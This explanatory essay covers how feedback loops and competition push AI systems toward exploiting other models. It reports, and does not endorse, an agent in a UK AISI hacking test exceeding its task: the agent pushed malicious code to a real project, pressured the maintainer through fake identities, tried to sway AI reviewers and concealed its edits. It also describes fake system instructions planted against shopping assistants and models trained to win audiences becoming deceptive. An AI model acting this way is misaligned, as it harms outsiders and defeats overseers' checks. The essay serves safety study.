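In a stronger candidate for selection outside the laboratory, people do the copying. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern found by reading hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands. A chatbot, usually GPT-4o, begins to write as a mystical character that claims to be self-aware. The user grows attached to the character and posts its writings online. Some of these are "seeds", prompts that lead other people's chatbots to produce similar characters. Others, called "spores", store the details of one character so users can restore it in a new conversation or in another company's model. Users also paste messages back and forth so two characters can converse.

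To spread this way, a seed must make a chatbot produce the character, and the result must move a person to repost the seed. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half of them worked. Suppose a seed works for half the people who try it, and one in 50 of those people reposts it. For the seed to spread, each post would then have to lead more than 100 people to try it.

Critics of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* think that users explain most of the spread. One commenter argues that people may repost the texts because they believe they are helping sentient beings, which would make this misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Lopez replies that the users' motives don't settle the matter, since a parasite's host could feel happy and want to share the feeling. Another commenter thinks the copying can be studied without asking whether the claims in the texts are true. The first commenter accepts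 that, but points out that predicting which texts will spread requires knowing what makes people pass them on. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, also examines what the comparison with parasites predicts.

The critic's point affects which texts spread. If users repost a text because it claims to be conscious, selection will favor moving claims of consciousness, and human readers have the weak spot as much as the chatbot does. Lopez reports that users design and test seeds for this purpose, so some of the selection is deliberate.

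The timing suggests the model mattered too. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a surge in April, and a decline in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. This looks like the swap test described earlier, in which a text loses its advantage when the reader changes. But GPT-4o was also the main writer of these texts, so retiring it would have reduced their number even if other chatbots had responded to them in the same way. OpenAI also brought the model back within days, and Lopez's account gives no counts of posts over time.

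Many of these texts are openly meant to enter the training data of future models. If that worked, later chatbots might produce such characters without a seed, and the loop would depend less on users. The texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred in 2026 often drifted toward similar themes, including consciousness, persistence and resonance, regardless of the idea they were supposed to spread. The models may have learned these themes from posts like the ones Lopez collected. The themes may also come from the tendencies of the model that wrote the variants, or from older science fiction about machines that become conscious.

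## Agents that compete for other agents' choices

A company that deploys a sales agent wants sales, whereas nobody had rewarded the chatbots on Reddit for getting their writing reposted. If a shopper's AI assistant does the buying, the sales agent succeeds only when that assistant chooses its product. The product is usually fixed by then, but the description can change with every customer, so almost any improvement has to come from the text.

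An agent selling to a buying model will be rewarded for changes that help the buyer, such as stating the right size, but also for changes that only sway the model, such as adding a claim it can't check. The same is true of publishers who want AI systems to cite them, agents that have to win votes, and agents that need another system's approval to finish a task.

### Training on an audience's choices

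In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on such choices. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. In each contest, the audience read two versions of a message, commented on both, and picked one.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the writing model trains only on the version that most of the audience picked and the reasoning it wrote before that version. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's comments, which can show it which parts of a message worked. They applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o then compared each test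 message with its source and flagged false or harmful content.

The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in contests against its untrained version.

| Task and type of flagged content | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
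| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also became more common in both models. Rejection fine-tuning produced slightly smaller gains on average and a similar pattern of harm. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

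In one of the sales pitches, for a watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model promised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, the model trained with text feedback raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't have caught either invention. A model that learns that specific details win, but has few to work with, may start making them up without planning to deceive.

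Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27, which could easily be chance. The paper's abstract reports this as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales figure comes from the other training method. The clearest result is Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to 49. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell, even though its posts became more popular.

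El and Zou also report strong correlations between success and harmful content in eight of ten cases. Each correlation appears to use only three points, the untrained model and its two trained versions, so it can't show that false claims caused the wins. In Qwen's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose while sales hardly changed. A more direct test would compare how often flagged and unflagged messages win.

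Selection alone may not explain why Qwen's disinformation on social media rose 2.4-fold under rejection fine-tuning, from 1.7% to 4.0%. Picking the better of two messages can at most double the share that has any given feature, by the limit on curation described earlier. The excess could be chance, or the training may have exaggerated a tendency in its examples. The limit doesn't account for such exaggeration because it assumes perfect learning.

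### What simulated readers can show

The 20 audience members had different biographies but all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. A majority vote among them averages out random errors but not the faults they share. The method is therefore good at picking out text that appeals to GPT-4o-mini in particular, and El and Zou acknowledge that the trained models may partly have learned to match its style.

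El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose between sales descriptions Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This suggests that, for sales, the changes that persuaded the simulated audience mostly persuade people too. El and Zou did not run the same check for elections or social media, where more of the flagged content was false.

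Harmful behavior increased less with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, although the gains in popularity were similar or larger. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by 6%. The harm depends on which audience is choosing, as one would expect if training adapts to that audience's tastes.

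El and Zou argue that using simulated buyers is not a limitation where AI assistants do the real buying, because a model then accurately represents the customer. This holds only if the assistants in real use respond like the simulated ones. A seller could ensure that they do by training against the assistant its customers use.

### Markets with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a market in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling. Each simulated customer has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. An assistant searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

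The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, in a restaurant with live music. The meal is then worth $40. Paying $18 at the right restaurant scores 22, and paying $18 at one without live music scores −18.

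When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. With an ordinary search tool, longer lists of results lowered the total. Going from three results to 100 in the larger restaurant market reduced it by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many were available.

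Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of this decline comes from a bias toward the first offer. All the models had this bias, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better ones. With a long list, an assistant is more likely to contact businesses that don't suit the customer, and one of those may be the first to reply. If three offers are equally good but the first is ten times as likely to be accepted as each of the others, the first gets 83% of the sales.

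The researchers also gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. Some contained invented awards, fake reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others contained fake system instructions telling assistants to choose that business or avoid its competitors. Because people wrote these texts in advance, they test how well assistants resist known attacks, but don't show whether competition would produce such attacks by itself.

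Competition could probably produce some of them. An invented award is similar to the invented silicone, which nobody had planted. Text written to look like a system instruction is much less likely to appear in ordinary sales writing, so selection would seldom have a first example to build on.

The bias toward early offers arose in ordinary trade without anyone deliberately introducing it, as did the preference for AI-written product descriptions in the studies of AI judges. Each run was independent, so businesses couldn't carry a successful habit from one market into the next, but they could keep using it in a lasting market. If replying first makes an offer ten times as likely to win, and three offers compete for each order, the curation formula implies that a rare habit of replying quickly would become 2.5 times as common with each round of copying.

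Speed is harmless if the offer is good, but a business can also save time by making an offer before asking what the customer needs. Selection would then work against the businesses that ask first. An assistant that waited for several offers and compared them in random order would remove most of the incentive to rush.

### A runaway loop without a search

Two programs can also drive each other to an absurd result when neither exploits the other. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

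Each seller's program set its price from the other seller's price. One charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, according to Eisen's calculation, quoted in Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*. The rival charged 99.83% of the first seller's price, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reported. The product of the two numbers is 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% each time both programs updated. Ten rounds are enough to raise the price of the more expensive copy from $2.2 million to its peak of $23.7 million, which it reached on April 18, when one of the sellers noticed.

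This loop has a growth factor above 1, like a pattern that spreads through curated text, but it involves no selection. The price rose because the programs applied two fixed multipliers. They didn't try different prices and keep the ones that worked, and the price could rise without a sale. A competing sales agent is different because its successes affect what it writes next, so it can find faults that nobody built into the rules.

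### An agent that attacked a real software project

An agent may also search for another party's weaknesses while working on a single task. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, observed this in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills. The agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

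The maintainer was human and refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which covered seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

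The conditions were unusual because UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or chosen the project as a target.

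Some of its targets were AI systems. UK AISI describes attempts to plant instructions where AI coding tools might follow them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in five of eight other runs that Anthropic examined, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to influence the reviewer. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left on the public internet, although the testers had not set up any channel between the runs.

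### Whether the agent understood what it was doing

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack would reflect a misunderstanding more than how the model treats real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study of this question across several models.

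When a task's history becomes too long for a model's input, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary from just before the attack and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16 added, the model attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack prevented it in 22 of 25 samples.

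Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behavior.

Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than the other models for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The clearly invalid reasons all supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task, but they lack the training information needed to confirm the cause.

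They then tested eight models in 100 simulated challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
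| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output stated that its tool results were fabricated.

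Newer Claude models attacked much less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that these models more often recognized that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs.

Behavior this serious seems to be rare outside such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems, and no others as serious. All four happened in security tests from the same partner, with safeguards off and an internet connection that the models had been told didn't exist. The search may have missed incidents, since it filtered the transcripts for signs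 of internet access and then relied on Claude to review those that remained. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

### When an agent is an adversary

An adversary has to look for faults deliberately, so the two pricing programs don't qualify. Neither does a business that happens to reply first and wins an order because of the assistant's bias.

El and Zou's sales models are harder to classify. Their training favored whatever the audience would choose, but a training process has no intentions. A model that writes "silicone" because similar pitches did well may only have acquired a habit. If it reasoned that buyers can't check the material and will like the claim, it has become an adversary, even if the pitch is identical. GPT-4o checked only the finished messages, not the reasoning behind them, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the reported rates of misrepresentation.

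Mythos 5 fits the definition more clearly. It needed the maintainer to approve code that an informed person would reject, and it wrote its messages to get that approval. When somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent was responding to the particular reader it had to get past, since a habit would not adjust to an objection in this way.

The agent's search was deliberate because deceiving the maintainer was a step in its plan. UK AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task, and the agent's final goal was indeed only to solve the challenge. But most human attackers also deceive people as a means to something else, such as money.

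The agent's belief that it was in a simulation doesn't change the classification either, because the messages were equally deceptive to the maintainer whatever the agent believed. The belief does matter for judging the model's values and predicting what it would do elsewhere. The replays suggest that correcting the belief alone would not have stopped the attack.

An agent can therefore be an adversary even when no person intends an attack. This affects the earlier estimate of how much protection a system needs, which tied the share of hostile inputs to the number of attackers. Software maintainers can often judge who might want to attack their project and why, but it is harder to predict which projects an agent will decide, correctly or not, are blocking its task.

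## How unintended pressure compares with deliberate attack

Mythos 5 targeted a particular maintainer, but most of the loops described so far have no target. Someone who attacks a bank's loan-approval model wants it to make one specific mistake, approving a fraudulent application. A publisher whose pages spread because an AI search engine cites them only wants citations, and would be just as happy to earn them honestly. The table compares a typical attacker with a fast loop and a slow one.

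| | Deliberate attacker | Training against an AI judge | Web search or hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process maximizes | A failure the attacker has picked | The judge's score | Citations, rankings or interviews |
| Attempts | Few or many, each with a cost and some risk of detection | Up to millions, nearly free | Many writers, a few versions each |
| Feedback | Seconds, if the attacker can query the reader | Every training step | Weeks or months, with much noise |
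| Unusual inputs | Can build text that nobody would write | Starts from the model's own writing and can move away from it | Stays close to ordinary writing |

A feedback loop can only spread failures that raise a score. If a ranking model wrongly demotes every page that has a certain phrase in its comments, publishers won't spread the phrase, but someone could post it under a rival's article.

Attackers also tend to lack an honest alternative. A fraudulent borrower can't get a loan by applying truthfully, whereas a publisher can write a better page. Loops therefore put the most pressure on a weak spot where good work is difficult, as in the training run where empty answers received more reward than real attempts at mathematics problems.

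A training run makes more attempts than most attackers could make, but an attacker can learn more from each one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that a Go player on FAR.AI's team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the attack on KataGo for use against Leela Zero, another strong program, and then often won.

Attackers can also find inputs that ordinary writing would never produce, such as one exact string of 40 arbitrary characters. If an attacker can see when a correct character brings the AI system closer to failing, 3,800 tries are enough (40 positions × 95 possible characters). Unintended selection could find the string the same way only if people published meaningless, partly correct strings and copied the ones that did slightly better.

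A trick that emerges from a feedback loop looks like normal writing, so a filter that blocks strange input may stop many deliberate attacks and still let it through.

### Why loops tend to find cheap tricks

Copying at first favors tricks that are already common, even over stronger ones. Suppose one trick appears in one text in a thousand and becomes 1.5 times as common each round, while a stronger one appears in one text in a million and triples each round. The weaker trick stays more common for about ten rounds, by which time each is in roughly 6% of texts. If someone fixes the AI system that reads these texts before then, the stronger trick never overtakes the weaker one.

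Common tricks are usually simple, such as a longer answer, more confident wording or a detail the reader can't check. They inflate a score without giving anyone control over the reader, so they usually lead to worse pages and wasted effort. An attacker can aim for something much more damaging, such as getting an agent to send out private files.

A simple trick can still cause serious harm if the score determines whether something dangerous goes ahead. For example, an AI reviewer might be slightly too lenient toward code changes whose descriptions say that all tests passed. Agents trained to win approval will write this more often, whether or not they ran the tests. If the code controls a hospital's infusion pumps, patients face the same danger as if someone had deliberately deceived the reviewer.

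Feedback loops can also do more damage than attackers because they repeat the same error many times. A fraudster may get a bank to approve one bad loan, but a misleading phrase that thousands of applicants copy affects thousands of decisions, and other banks that use the same model will make the same mistakes. The harm lasts longest when the errors look normal. In one test of shared notes, most of the wrong hospital answers looked normal.

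### Can system design manage the risk?

Raff and colleagues first set out their case against attack-resistant models in 2023. Besides the cost formula described earlier, they point out that attackers usually have an easier option. Someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis can change the patient's record, which takes much less work than secretly altering a scan so that a model misreads it. Attackers also seldom know the model well. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation of attacks on image models that always worked with full knowledge of the model but worked at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge.

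Raff and colleagues also examined eight attacks that other publications had presented as real or practical. Criminals made money from only one, in which they used stolen photos and faked video to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million. The researchers think the office could have made this much harder by checking fingerprints or registering people in person.

This is a strong argument about attackers, but much of it doesn't apply to loops. A training process can only change the answers, so it has no easier option. It can also work from the judge's scores alone, without information about how the judge works.

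The proposed design fixes also have to work against unintended pressure. Barriers to access, such as requiring a credit card to sign up, discourage attackers but don't stop a trick from spreading among honest, paying customers. Handwritten rules can help more. A minimum answer length would have blocked the one-word answers in the failed training run, although training might then have produced longer empty answers.

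Random audits work against both kinds of pressure, and they don't require anyone to guess who might want to attack. If people carefully check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no exploited weak spot, they can be about 95% confident that the true share of such decisions is below 1%. But an audit goes out of date faster in a loop. A pattern at 1% that gains 2 points of score under strong selection, as in the earlier worked example, would reach 36% two rounds later. The auditors must also be able to recognize the error, which is hard if the text fools people too.

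Another fix is to have a person approve new training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from live Twitter posts with no such check, and users taught it to write racist messages. Raff and colleagues suggest that reviewing the data and each update would have greatly reduced the risk. Review can keep bad posts out of the training data whatever their intent, so it would also have helped if the posts had been accidental.

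Their own formula leaves room for exceptions. Let k be how many times as much an exploited error costs as an ordinary one. With the earlier symbols, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that exploit it, their cost equation gives a break-even loss of accuracy of

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

If A is 95%, p is 0.1% and k is 100, a resistant model is worth having even if it is 8.6 percentage points less accurate, not counting the cost of training it.

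Raff and colleagues recommend taking these attacks seriously where success would be very profitable, where a company supplies models to others, and where governments or their suppliers are involved. A judge that helps train a widely sold model arguably belongs in the supplier category, because customers inherit whatever the model learned from the judge's faults. Yet by the paper's criteria, such a judge is an unlikely target because it is internal. The paper's way of deciding which models are at risk therefore doesn't work for loops, although its general advice, to try design changes before resorting to a resistant model, still applies well.

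### Other reasons for doubt

The evidence so far mostly suggests that loops on the open web are too weak to matter, since few tricks work widely and publishers get poor feedback. Nobody appears to have measured a weak spot spreading there from one round to the next. Training against a judge, however, has already produced a collapse.

Web loops may also grow stronger as better models write the pages. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that a system surrounded by much more powerful optimizers must be secure as well as useful, or they will exploit it for their own goals. A small ranker that reads pages from the best writing models would be in roughly that position, although those models would need some feedback from the ranker to exploit it.

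Developers also replace their readers, which could stop a trick before it spreads. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter so that attacks stop working. How well this works against a loop depends on how many rounds fit into a quarter. The earlier pattern, which starts in one text in 10,000 and wins 88% of its contests between two texts, would be in only about 0.05% of texts when the new reader arrived if rounds were monthly, but in 14% if they were weekly. If each text competed with many others instead of one, the pattern would reach about 4% even with monthly rounds.

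Those figures are based on the assumption that the new reader lacks the old fault. That may be too optimistic, because models from different companies share many preferences, and a developer who retrains a reader on text that the reader has already approved could strengthen the fault.

The most serious of these doubts is that a model's own motives are the larger danger. On this view, a judge that overrates empty phrases produces a useless model, which its developer will notice and fix because nobody would pay for it. But a capable model that deceives people to reach a goal could cause a disaster even without a loop.

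This is right about crude tricks, but it assumes that exploiting a judge always makes a model visibly worse. Suppose a judge sometimes rewards a model for concealing a mistake. The developer sees a product that works and gets good scores, while training makes concealment more common. When the developer later finds and penalizes some of the concealment, the model may stop concealing mistakes or may get better at concealing them. The latter happened in Google's small training run, where pressure on a model's written reasoning taught it to stop mentioning its shortcuts. So unintended pressure may be one source of the behavior these sceptics worry about. How often it is the source is unknown, and the cause of Mythos 5's conduct, for instance, is still uncertain.

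### Helper models used in training

FAR.AI's essay takes nearly the opposite view to Raff and colleagues on internal models. The table gives FAR.AI's March 2023 ratings of the main model's ability and incentive to exploit a helper. FAR.AI calls these ratings subjective.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main model's answers | Medium | High | High |
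| Helpers assist in judging work that people can't easily check | Medium | High | High |
| The main model imitates examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| An imitating model consults copies of itself, and its successor learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| A tool tests or inspects the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The self-consulting method gets a medium rating because the model has good information about its own faults but a reason to avoid questions that would trigger them. But if one copy of the model failed, its bad answer could spread through the rest of the work.

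Isolating the computers from the internet protects a model from outside attackers, but it doesn't protect a helper from the model that the helper scores or inspects. Restricting what that model can learn about the helper may be more useful.

The essay defines the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gives a 20% chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it is solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it is never solved.

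The failed training run supports the high rating for reward models, at least as a description of what can happen. The rating for inspection tools may now be too low. It is based on the assumption that a model has little information about the checks, but some newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

A good reply to FAR.AI's argument about reward models is that a judge only has to score the answers the current model writes, not resist every possible input. Suppose developers train the model for a while, ask people to compare its latest answers, update the judge and continue. Any trick the model has started to use will show up in those answers, and people can mark it down. Each update then makes it safe to train a little further, and a judge with many weak spots just needs more updates.

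The essay partly anticipates this, saying that an overseer has a chance to correct itself if people notice the exploit in time. How many corrections that takes is still in dispute. If the overseer generalizes well from a few examples, updating it takes little work, but if people have to mark down nearly every exploit separately, training may produce new ones faster than they can respond.

Other repairs have had mixed results. Training a small judge on 20,000 empty answers protected it from phrases that weren't among them. In FAR.AI's Go experiments, though, an opponent trained from scratch needed only 0.3% of KataGo's training time to win decisively against the ordinary version, and 6%, about 20 times as much, to do so against a version hardened against the attack.

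Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a more direct test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters against judges with 70 or 160 million, and used a model with 7 billion in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the largest model compared pairs of the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new judge on these comparisons, then trained the language model against that judge.

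After one round, optimizing hard enough against the judge drove the stand-in's rating of the answers below zero. By the fourth round, the ratings stayed positive under the same pressure, provided the language model restarted from its original state each round. Keeping all the old comparisons along with the new ones worked best. So the reply is largely right for this setup, but the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

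When the researchers continued training a model that had already exploited its judge, instead of restarting it, the model did not recover, and its average rating was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Updating the judge after the damage is therefore not enough. Developers also need to discard the model that learned the exploit, which means they lose the training they have already done.

The experiment doesn't show what happens when the raters are fooled too, because Wolf and colleagues treated their stand-in's judgments as correct. The models were also tiny by current standards. In an experiment mentioned earlier, retraining a reward model on answers from the model exploiting it could reinforce the reward model's errors, so the outcome depends on how the reward model is updated.

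A developer can also reduce the pressure directly by choosing among a few ordinary answers instead of searching for the highest-scoring one, though a rival that searches harder may then get higher scores from the same judge. Operators of search engines and hiring tools have less control, because they can change the AI that reads the content but can't make every publisher or applicant go back to an earlier draft.

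### Do open systems already have attackers?

Someone who takes weak spots seriously might still think unintended pressure doesn't matter. They could argue that developers of any system open to the public must already defend it against people who look for its faults, and that those defenses will also cover loops.

Recent news gives the premise some support. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

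*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were using automated tools with cheap open models to probe all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker simply asked a model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

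But these attackers used AI to break into ordinary computer systems, not to find texts that fool a ranking model or an AI judge. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). That fits Raff and colleagues' point that attackers take the easiest route. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

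Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers who run into the safeguards of older open models can start a new session and try again. If a model refused a harmful request 90% of the time, independently in each session, an attacker would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 sessions. The attacker only has to keep trying and doesn't need to understand the model, so this kind of attack is already close to a blind search.

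Cheaper attempts also make more systems worth attacking. If each attempt costs $500 and one in a hundred works, an attack is profitable only when success is worth more than $50,000. At $5 an attempt, that threshold falls to $500. Raff and colleagues expected the balance to shift over time and advised companies to include resistant models in their long-term plans.

A popular open system that controls anything valuable probably almost always has attackers. A small museum's search tool may be just as open but have no attackers who care how it ranks pages. Openness only means that attackers could submit text, and hackers who target a website may not be testing every AI model behind it.

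Even where attacks are common, defending against them doesn't necessarily deal with loops. A shopping assistant can learn to ignore fake system instructions and still accept the first offer it gets. Attackers look for failures they can profit from, and may leave alone a bias that slightly favors thousands of ordinary sellers. The argument that defending against attackers also deals with loops is strongest for systems that face constant, varied attacks on the same scores that ordinary users want to raise, because defenders there may well find the easy tricks first.

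### Systems with neither

Readers in closed systems are more likely to be free of pressure, but keeping outsiders away doesn't guarantee this. A judge in a training run has no outside attackers, yet it is part of one of the strongest known feedback loops. An office agent that keeps notes for trusted colleagues can also be in a feedback loop if people delete only the errors they notice. A model that checks employees' expense claims may face both unintended pressure and deliberate attack, since honest staff learn which wording gets approved and a few people will cheat.

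Capable agents make it harder to call a system free of adversaries, because an agent working in a company's internal network could treat a colleague's review as an obstacle, much as Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's review.

An AI system faces neither attackers nor a feedback loop when its inputs come from a source with no stake in its answers and its answers don't affect what it reads next. One example is a model that catalogs a company's old paper records. People wrote the records decades before the model existed, and nobody will rewrite them in response to its answers. The model will still make mistakes, but testing it on a random sample of the records should give a fair estimate of how many.

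Small changes to this setup can create pressure. If the company asks the model for a hundred versions of each catalog entry and keeps the one that an AI checker scores highest, the checker is now under pressure even though the archive is the same. The random sample would then have to come from the entries the checker picked, because the checker's faults will be more common among those.
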